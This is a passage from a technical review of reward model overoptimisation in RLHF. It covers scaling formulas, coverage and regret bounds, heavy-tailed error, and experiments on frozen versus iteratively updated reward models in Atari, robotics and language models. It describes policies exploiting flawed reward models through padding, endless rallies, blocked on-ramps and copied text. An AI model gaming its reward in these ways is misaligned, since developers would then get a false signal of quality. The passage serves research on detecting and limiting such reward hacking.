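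Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at the maximum.) With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 responses. The whole gain would disappear at d = 5, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak.

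For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. The peak is therefore at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

The gain disappears at e times the peak distance, which is about 7.4 times the peak KL. Because b appears in an exponent, a modest reduction in b can move the peak a long way. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot be right very close to that point. The team chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

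Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000 (a KL of about 10) well. The formula is an empirical fit and does not follow from a theory of how reward models fail.

Larger reward models allowed more useful optimisation. With 90,000 training comparisons, both constants changed smoothly with reward model size under best-of-n sampling. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed and *b* fell as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues interpret *a* as reflecting ordinary noise, like that in the best-of-16 example, and *b* as mostly reflecting failures on responses unlike the training data. If so, larger reward models generalised better to the responses that optimisation produced.

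More data also helped reward models of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they all predicted preferences barely better than chance. Larger models generally improved faster once past that threshold. Training a reward model on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a test loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The constants a and b varied less regularly with data quantity than with model size.

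The team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. The team tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model could behave differently.

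Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did to reach the same reward-model score. The two methods' gold scores were more similar at equal reward-model scores than at equal KL, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A safe KL for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe KL for another.

Individual answers can depart from the average pattern. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model's best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its best of 100 was an irrelevant answer about a tornado, which had a higher reward-model score but a gold score of −0.34. Its best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so a higher gold score does not always mean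 a better answer. The experiment measures how well a reward model generalises from the gold model's judgements and leaves out the errors people make when judging.

### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference data. The paper used GPT-4's judgements of the policy's answers as a substitute for gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that scores rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

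In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models, and focused on how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n that gave the highest average gold score.

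That peak grew roughly in proportion to √log M, plus a constant. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √log M was too small to show which was better for this model. With the larger reward models and error-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. The pattern also held when the team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

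Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. It treats each response's true reward as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, so even a perfect analysis of the data can only identify good responses among those. The highest of 2M normal draws grows roughly as √log M. If K is the KL the policy may use and p is the probability that a response is relevant to a given prompt, the improvement in true reward is at most

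$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

When the KL limit K is small, it determines the maximum improvement, which grows with √K. This matches the straight line in d. When K is large, the amount of data determines the maximum, and moving further from the starting policy cannot raise it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling M raises the recommended limit by only about 0.7.

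The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but a real reward model is a neural network that generalises from shared features, though not always correctly. It is encouraging that the theory fit real models even though the gold scores were not normally distributed. However, the experiments used only offline comparisons, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. It is unknown whether the same relationship holds for human judgements, or when people judge the policy's latest responses.

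Results for newer kinds of reward model are less settled. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that give verdicts as text and found higher gold ratings with larger policies and with larger reward models. It covered only 16 combinations and did not repeat them with different random seeds. It does not treat its fits of gold score against KL as evidence, because the processing behind the KL values could not be fully reconstructed.

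### When low error guarantees a good policy

In the padding example, the reward model's error is 7 on padded answers and zero on all others. Its average error is 0.07 on the original responses, but it rises to 7 for a policy that writes only padded answers. Whether a low average error is reassuring depends on how much more often the optimised policy will produce the responses that the model gets wrong.

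Theorists express this in terms of regret, which is the true reward of the best available policy, π*, minus the true reward of the policy that training produces, π̂. The reward model may undervalue π* and overvalue π̂, but it does not give π* a higher expected score, because π̂ is by definition the policy with the highest expected score. The regret can therefore be no larger than the average error on π* plus the average error on π̂.

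Let P₀ again be the distribution of responses that people judged, and suppose that neither policy produces any response more than C times as often as P₀ does. The average error on each policy is then at most C times the average error on P₀, so

$$\text{regret} \le 2C\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}|\varepsilon|$$

If C is finite and fixed, reducing the average error to zero reduces the regret to zero. But the error may need to be extremely small. For a policy that writes only padded answers, C is 100 if one judged response in 100 was padded, and 10,000 if one in 10,000 was. In the second case, the average error on the judged data would be only 0.0007, but the policy would be just as bad as in the first. If no judged response was padded, C is infinite, and even zero error on the judged data does not guarantee low regret.

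*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a more general bound on regret for training with a KL penalty. The bound depends on the variance of the error on the labelled responses and on a coverage factor, which corresponds to C. If scores are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large when the optimised policy often produces responses that are very rare in the labelled data.

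*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reports that training a policy simply to maximise the estimated reward requires data covering every policy that could be optimal under one of the candidate reward functions. Pessimistic methods, which lower uncertain scores, need less coverage. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that, even when the estimated reward converges to the true one, a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds.

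A KL penalty can also limit C. In theory, the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If all scores lie within a range of 7 points, no response can become more than e^(7/β) times as likely as before. This is about 1,100 when β = 1 and 1.2 million when β = 0.5. A stronger penalty therefore gives a tighter guaranteed limit on C when the judged responses came from the reference policy. This guarantee requires the scores to have a limited range, which reward models do not usually impose.

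### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues study what happens without such a limit. They prove that if the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected score whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof assumes that the score depends only on the finished response, as it normally does for a language model, but does not require error and true reward to be independent.

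The policy in the proof almost always behaves like the reference policy, but on rare occasions it produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Making such responses 1% of the output raises the average score by about 10 or more and gives a KL of only 0.15. If the tail follows the same power law, one response in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. Making those responses 0.001% of the output also raises the average by about 10, but the KL is only 0.0003.

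With normally distributed scores, this strategy requires a larger KL divergence as the scores become more extreme. Raising the average by 1 using only scores above 10 requires a KL divergence of about 5, and using only scores above 20 requires about 10. Shifting the whole distribution up by 1 requires only 0.5.

If true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same true reward. If the reward model gives that policy an enormous score, the score must come from error, and the policy is essentially no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

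Their result is much more favourable when error and true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then makes the best policy's true reward increase without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think a real training run is more likely to increase both score and KL. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring random text and responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The team then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. Producing the best of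 them 1% of the time would have required a KL of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was a poor exploit.

These findings suggest that heavy tails do not explain the falling gold scores in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that responses with large reward errors also tend to be bad. They cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would have found more extreme scores.

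Putting an upper and lower limit on the score prevents the catastrophic case. This is reasonable when extreme scores carry no useful information, but it can create a new misspecification when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to stop a large loss from growing once the score reached its lower limit. Capping also doesn't correct errors within the limits, such as a padded answer that scores 5 when it deserves −2.

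### KL penalties and early stopping

In practice, developers limit exploitation mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point or by ending training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two methods had much the same effect. They trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. At a given KL, the penalised policies had higher reward-model scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

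*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradually weakening the penalty gave notably better results than keeping it fixed. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy worked better still. According to the paper, each reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model has been accurate so far, while letting it move further overall.

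Early stopping requires knowing when true reward has peaked, which the reward model's own score cannot show. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, true reward may start to fall while the score is still rising, so waiting for the score to level off can be too late. The formulas above could predict the peak, but fitting a and b requires gold scores or human judgements of outputs from the policy being optimised. Developers therefore need some independent check on quality, even if they use it only to decide when to stop.

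Stopping training at the right time can work better than adding a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty preventing training from reaching some better policies.

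Best-of-n sampling involves the same compromise. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version that usually, but not always, picks a high-scoring response. Ordinary best-of-n is preferable if the reward model is perfect. Otherwise, the paper's bound on true reward is highest at an intermediate selection strength, because stronger selection increases both the potential gain and the effect of the model's errors.

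In the padding example, stopping at the best point, n = 13, gives an expected true reward of about 1.2. If the reward model scored padded answers correctly, the best of 1,000 responses would have an expected true reward of about 3.2. No choice of n can reach 3.2 while padded answers still score 5. Correcting their score requires someone to judge a padded answer, and optimisation makes such answers easier to find. They make up 1% of the original responses but 63% of the winners at n = 100, so a person judging a handful of those winners would almost certainly see one.

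## Frozen and updated reward models in games and simulated robots

The first evidence that fresh judgements can stop a policy from exploiting its reward model came from experiments in 2017 and 2018 by overlapping teams from OpenAI and DeepMind. Both teams trained policies to play Atari video games, and the 2017 team also trained policies to control simulated robots. The researchers hid the tasks' built-in reward from the policy and used it to measure true performance. In the games, they covered the on-screen score with a black patch. Each team compared reward models that kept receiving judgements with reward models that did not.

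### Collecting every judgement at the start

Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, human comparison and reward-model fitting in parallel, so new comparisons covered what the policy had recently done. The first batch, which was 500 comparisons for an Atari game and a quarter of the total for a robot task, came from an untrained policy that acted at random. The team collected the rest during training at a falling rate, which in Atari had halved after about 5 million frames. They wanted a usable reward model early but needed later labels to adapt it to situations that the policy reached only after improving. In Atari, they fitted the model to only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

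The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The robot experiments used 700 labels and averaged five runs, and the Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and mostly averaged three runs (the version with only early labels seems to have had 5,000). All these labels were synthetic: a program, called an oracle, chose whichever of two clips had the higher total true reward.

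The version without later feedback performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy visits different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early states captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some policies trained on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because a random player constantly misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent, so the early clips contained little information about winning points.

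The oracle made no labelling mistakes, so mislabelling did not cause the rallies. It would have ranked a winning shot above another stretch of the rally, but it received no such comparisons after training began. The experiment does not show whether the labels had to cover the current policy's play or just a wider range of play. A fixed set of comparisons that included skilled play might also have prevented the rallies.

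### Freezing a reward model that had worked

The next experiment trained reward models on labels from a much wider range of play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games. They chose three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because these are hard to explore. Policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress in the last two, so the team added recordings of an expert player, which the policy learned to imitate before training on the learned reward.

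Training lasted 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. The reward model stayed fixed during each round. After each round, the software drew random pairs of 1.7-second clips from the latest play, the annotator compared them, and the team trained the reward model further on all the labels so far. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected before the first round. The schedule's formula gives about 50 comparisons after the first round and about five after the last. The labelled clips covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the policy's experience.

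For each game, the team then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better than policies trained with continuing feedback in any game, although having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

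The reward models still had loopholes, even though the labels had covered the original policy's whole development. Ibarz and colleagues link these loopholes to the timing of the learned reward, which generally matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. For example, suppose a reward model gives points for approaching a jewel as well as for picking it up. The total over a normal game would be about right, but a policy could keep collecting reward by repeatedly approaching the jewel and backing away, without ever picking it up.

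With continuing feedback, the team found no persistent exploitation in any of the nine games, and they conclude that online feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of labelling an exploit. The new policy could have reached states that the original policy never visited, a problem that McKinney and colleagues later studied in simulated running. A more direct test would resume the feedback after the collapse and measure whether the game score recovered.

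### How a comparison corrects an exploit

In Ibarz and colleagues' training procedure, annotators can mark down an exploit as soon as it makes up a significant part of the policy's behaviour.

1. The policy finds a behaviour that the reward model overrates, and training makes the behaviour more common.
2. The software draws a pair of clips in which one shows the exploit and the other shows ordinary play.
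3. The annotator prefers the ordinary play.
4. Refitting the reward model to all the labels, including the new one, lowers the exploit's score relative to ordinary play.
5. The policy trains on the new scores and moves away from the exploit. It learns partly from stored experience, which the software scores again with the latest reward model, so the correction also applies to earlier instances of the exploit.

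The second step depends on chance. If the exploit fills a fraction f of the latest round, a random pair has a probability of 2f(1 − f) of containing one clip with the exploit and one without. For an exploit that fills 1% of the round, this is about 2%, so an early round with 50 comparisons would have a 63% chance of including such a pair, but a late round with five would have only a 10% chance. If the exploit grew to 20% of the round, five comparisons would have an 85% chance. Rare exploits can therefore go uncorrected for many rounds.

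The formula also gives a probability of zero when f is 1. If the policy does nothing but exploit the reward model, every new pair compares the exploit with itself, and the annotator cannot express a preference for ordinary play. The correction works best while the policy still behaves normally some of the time. (Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this did not improve on random selection.)

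For the fourth step, suppose the exploit scores 5 points above ordinary play. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 99.3% predicted chance that the annotator will prefer the exploit. If the annotator prefers the ordinary clip instead, the comparison adds −log(0.0067), or about 5.0, to the loss, whereas agreement would have added only 0.007. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap. At a gap of 5, the slope is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so this label pulls the scores together about as strongly as a single comparison can.

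Both teams, however, used the 10% allowance for random answers, which changes the predicted probability of the annotator's choice to

$$0.9 \times 0.0067 + 0.05 = 0.056$$

The loss falls from 5.0 to 2.9 and the slope from 0.99 to 0.11, so a single contrary label has about one-ninth of the effect on the scores that it has under the plain formula. At this level of confidence in the reward model, the adjusted formula implies an 89% chance that a contrary label was a random answer. The allowance therefore weakens the correction of the reward model's most confident errors, and an annotator may have to reject the same exploit several times.

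The label also doesn't specify which score should change, so refitting can lower the exploit's score, raise the ordinary clip's score, or do both. If the ordinary clip shows mediocre play, raising its score may correct the ranking but leave mediocre play scored too highly.

### Oracle labels, setbacks and reward pits

Most of the labels in the Atari experiments came from an oracle that knew the game score and responded immediately. Human contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds, so an exploit could continue for more than a million steps before anyone judged it. The contractors also mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the oracle's labels at similar rates, results worsened little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

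Even with online feedback, the game score dropped temporarily in some runs while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Such drops are to be expected, because random sampling is unlikely to find an exploit until it is fairly common.

In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human labels produced clearly worse results than labels from the oracle, partly because people rewarded something other than the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so missing the ball was sometimes worthwhile because it led to an easy hit when play restarted.

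The annotators also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to explore in particular directions. Rewarding progress towards a goal, called reward shaping, can help a policy find distant rewards. Here, it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the policy got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour because the reward model scored it highly. As with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object, more labels of the same kind would reinforce the error.

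Shaping worked better in some of the 2017 experiments. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The resulting policy outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the real score, and that second policy had rarely passed a car through random exploration. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

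Online feedback can also leave a policy with a poor strategy even when the labels are correct. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface before it runs out of air, and none of the policies trained by Ibarz and colleagues learned to surface. The team had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the policy gained more from the extra time to shoot enemies than it lost to the penalty. Comparisons also did not convey how much more valuable it was to rescue divers and bring them to the surface. The policy scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score.

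### Tests on robots and control tasks since 2018

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used further feedback to correct a learned reward on physical robots. Their reward model was a classifier that estimated, from a camera image, the probability that the robot had finished its task. A policy could exploit the classifier by reaching states that differed from the training images and were misclassified as success. The system therefore showed the user, at regular intervals, the image with the highest estimated probability of success since the last query and asked whether the task was complete.

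This finds exploits much more easily than random sampling does, because an exploit is a failure that the classifier scores as a success. Singh and colleagues found that it also worked better than querying the images the classifier was least sure of. With 25 to 75 queries per run and one to four hours of practice, the robots learned to push mugs onto a coaster, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object. The full method also used images from the policy's own attempts as examples of failure, so the queries were not the only safeguard against exploitation.

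*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later examined how well online feedback works when labels are imperfect. It used simulated teachers with human-like faults to train policies on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. The paper tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer one called PEBBLE. Both worked fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time or chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In most of the tasks, reducing or increasing the number of queries over time had no large advantage over keeping it constant, so the falling label rate of the early experiments may not be important.

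*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) came closer to testing the correction directly, because it started with rewards that policies were already exploiting. These rewards were hand-written, so the original errors came from a designer's choices rather than poor generalisation. In one task, a traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The policy had its autonomous vehicles block a motorway on-ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast by preventing other vehicles from joining. The other three tasks were insulin treatment, pandemic lockdowns and a small grid world in which the policy waters tomatoes.

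Their method keeps the original reward and trains a network to add a correction to it. In each round, an oracle compares attempts by the current policy with attempts by a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. This lets the oracle compare the exploit with other behaviour even if the current policy does nothing else. The loss function also discourages changes to the score of the preferred attempt, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the rejected one. When the team used the standard loss instead, the correction wrongly raised the reward for the reference policy's poor actions, and results became less stable.

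In all four tasks, the repaired reward produced policies that matched or beat those from every alternative the team tested, except training on the true reward. One alternative learned a reward from scratch with online feedback, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. Its results could fluctuate or get worse as comparisons accumulated, because small changes in the reward sometimes caused large changes in the policy. Without access to the true reward, a developer would not know which round had produced a good policy. So although exploitation did not persist under online feedback in the Atari experiments, a new batch of labels may not improve the policy.

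Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the finished reward, as in the Atari freezing experiment, and it worked reliably across random seeds. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, policies did as well or better when trained for longer than during the repair. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made the policy worse. A repaired reward can therefore work for newly trained policies but still fail under stronger optimisation. The main results averaged only three runs, and each round used between 361 and 6,241 synthetic comparisons, which would be expensive to collect from experts.

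Refitting a reward model can also fail even with informative labels. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model on demonstrations and then tried to fine-tune it on comparisons. As soon as the training objective changed, the gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the model, fell to nearly zero and the model stopped improving. Keeping the original reward and learning a separate correction worked much better on the paper's robot tasks. However, this approach struggled to repair the reward in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tasks, even with many comparisons. The version they tested chose which attempts to compare by uncertainty and did not use the reference policy.

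Researchers still use online feedback in control tasks, mostly with synthetic labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) updates reward models during training on six simulated tasks and measures the results with a hidden true reward, as the 2017 experiments did. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from human preferences uses an oracle because human judgements cost too much.

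In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person intervened when a physical robot arm behaved badly on three tasks, and the training method treated each intervention as a preference about how the robot should act. Because the person can respond while the bad behaviour is happening, the correction does not depend on the software later selecting the right pair of clips to compare.

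## Repeated rounds of feedback for language models

Collecting and checking judgements of text takes time, so developers of language models usually gather further feedback in separate rounds, a procedure called iterated RLHF. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People compare the responses to each prompt.
3. The team retrains the reward model on these comparisons, usually together with older ones.
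4. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the new reward model, which stays frozen until the next round.

The team must still decide which comparisons to keep, which policy to train from, and how long each round should last. Discarding old comparisons focuses the reward model on current responses, but the new model may then overrate responses with faults that the old comparisons penalised. Continuing to train the latest policy saves work but keeps any exploit it has learned, while returning to the original policy loses real progress. Shorter rounds give an exploit less time to spread but leave the team less time to check its labels.

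### From continuous updates to batches

Ziegler and colleagues updated the reward model within a single training run. Their policy trained on 2 million responses. With N₀ labels at the start and N in total, the number of labels they required before response n was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

This schedule required 75% of the later labels by the halfway point, and the software paused training whenever the labellers fell behind. At each retraining, the reward model started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

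The team compared this online procedure with an offline one that used the same number of labels, all on text from the original model. Labellers from the workforce that had supplied the training labels then judged which policy wrote better text. The researchers warn that this test shows how well a policy satisfies those labellers, but not whether the labellers' judgements match what the researchers care about.

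| Task | Labels per policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations of a story | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, which does not match its table of results. Online feedback made no real difference to style, perhaps because a language model needs very few examples to learn what cheerful text looks like. It seemed to matter for summaries, but the researchers warn that training runs vary a good deal and that they could not afford to repeat them with human labellers.

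Fresh feedback also failed to correct a fault in the online summaries, which consisted largely of whole sentences copied from the source (71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news). Labellers preferred them to summaries written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Most of the summaries were in fact accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news). But the researchers had wanted something better than copying, and every new batch of labels rewarded copying.

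They blamed the online set-up for their failure to notice this. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. A bug in any one of labelling, reward modelling or policy training also stopped the other two. They concluded that the right compromise was to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains on it.

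Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches the following year and supervised their labellers much more closely. In the earlier project, labellers had agreed with the researchers on 46% of four-way choices between Reddit summaries, while the researchers agreed with one another on about 60%. In the new project, which used pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed among themselves (73%). Each batch included summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. Labellers could therefore compare a new summary with an old one, which is informative even if all of the current policy's summaries share a fault.

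The project also produced an early demonstration of overoptimisation in a language model. The team trained policies against an earlier version of its reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The main reward models were more reliable on text from an optimised policy, agreeing with the labellers 62% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from a policy trained with human feedback. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with them about 50% of the time, which is chance level.

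Rounds on this scale take a lot of labour and compute. Labelling the comparisons took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the largest policy took about 320 GPU-days.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic with first using the iterated approach, in 2022, to fix a reward model's poor robustness and calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people agree with 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. Anthropic's model was poorly calibrated on high-scoring responses, which the team attributed to a lack of such responses in its data. Sampling from an improved policy supplies them. In every round, the team restarted the policy from the version that existed before reinforcement learning.

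### Why fresh samples improve coverage

Suppose the starting policy pads one response in 10,000. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so it has an 18% chance of including a padded one. If a round of optimisation makes padding 100 times as frequent, the next 1,000 comparisons will include about 20 padded responses. Finding 20 padded responses from the starting policy would take about 100,000 comparisons.

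Coverage theory expresses this with the factor C from the regret bound, which is the largest factor by which a policy over-produces any response relative to the judged data. When people judge a policy's own responses, C for that policy is 1, so a reward model with low average error on the judged responses also has low average error on the policy's responses. But when the reward model changes, the policy changes too, and the comparisons then cover the previous policy's responses. Making only small changes to the policy between rounds keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

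The regret bound also includes the reward model's error on the best available policy. New comparisons do not reduce this error if the current policy never produces the responses that the best policy would. Iterated feedback is therefore better at lowering the scores of overrated responses than at discovering underrated ones.

More offline data cannot always replace further rounds of feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Given unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, training finds the version of the reward model that best fits those responses. A different version would generally be the best fit for the current policy's responses, and training will not find it however much of the old data is added.

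Suppose, as an extreme example, that a reward model can use only the length of an answer. People prefer the longer of two short answers because it says more, and the shorter of two long answers because the extra length is padding. They have no preference between a short answer and a long one. If the starting policy writes 90% short answers and 10% long ones, then 81% of pairs contain two short answers and only 1% contain two long ones. The best fit therefore rewards length, and collecting more comparisons from the same policy doesn't change that. Once training has changed the mixture to 10% short and 90% long, the best fit to new comparisons penalises length.

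### How the gap changed over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated training directly, with a gold reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models they trained had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of requests to a chatbot, and the gold model chose the better of two answers to each. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so little besides the reward model's accuracy restrained the policy. The team ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

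They varied one decision at a time:

| Decision | Options compared | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Everything |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest; the average score of all so far; the lowest score of all so far; a model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
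| Where to start the policy | The original policy; the latest policy; a point between the latest policy and its own starting point | The original policy |

When all the comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted each round, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank from round to round, and the gold score achieved at a given KL rose. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains were small after three rounds.

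The rounds differed most at high KL. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. Answers in this experiment had at most 256 tokens, so at a KL of 200 a typical token was at least twice as likely as under the starting policy. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive beyond that KL with all three ways of handling the comparisons.

This result separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of more labels. A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons was much harder to exploit in the fourth round than in the first, although it had 1,000 comparisons both times. The difference was where the comparisons came from. Keeping the comparisons from every round helped further, but this advantage is harder to interpret because that reward model had four times as much data by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute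 the advantage to the quantity of data, in line with the earlier gold-model experiments. Variety probably helped as well, because a restarted policy writes ordinary responses first and optimised ones later, and the reward model has to score both kinds correctly.

Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the data from those rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data by the time training reached the fourth round. But training the policy this way requires running every earlier reward model on every response.

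Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every setup the team tried. The team also compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale, because an average can hide large errors on a few high-scoring responses. The two distributions diverged again at high KL in every round, and they diverged fastest in the first. Each new reward model was accurate over a wider region than the last, but the policy could still leave that region.

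#### Whether policies recover from early exploitation

When each round continued from the latest policy, later training did not undo early exploitation of the reward model. The policy overoptimised its reward model in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round, with comparisons sampled in the same way. The reward model was therefore receiving useful corrections, but the overoptimised policy could not use them.

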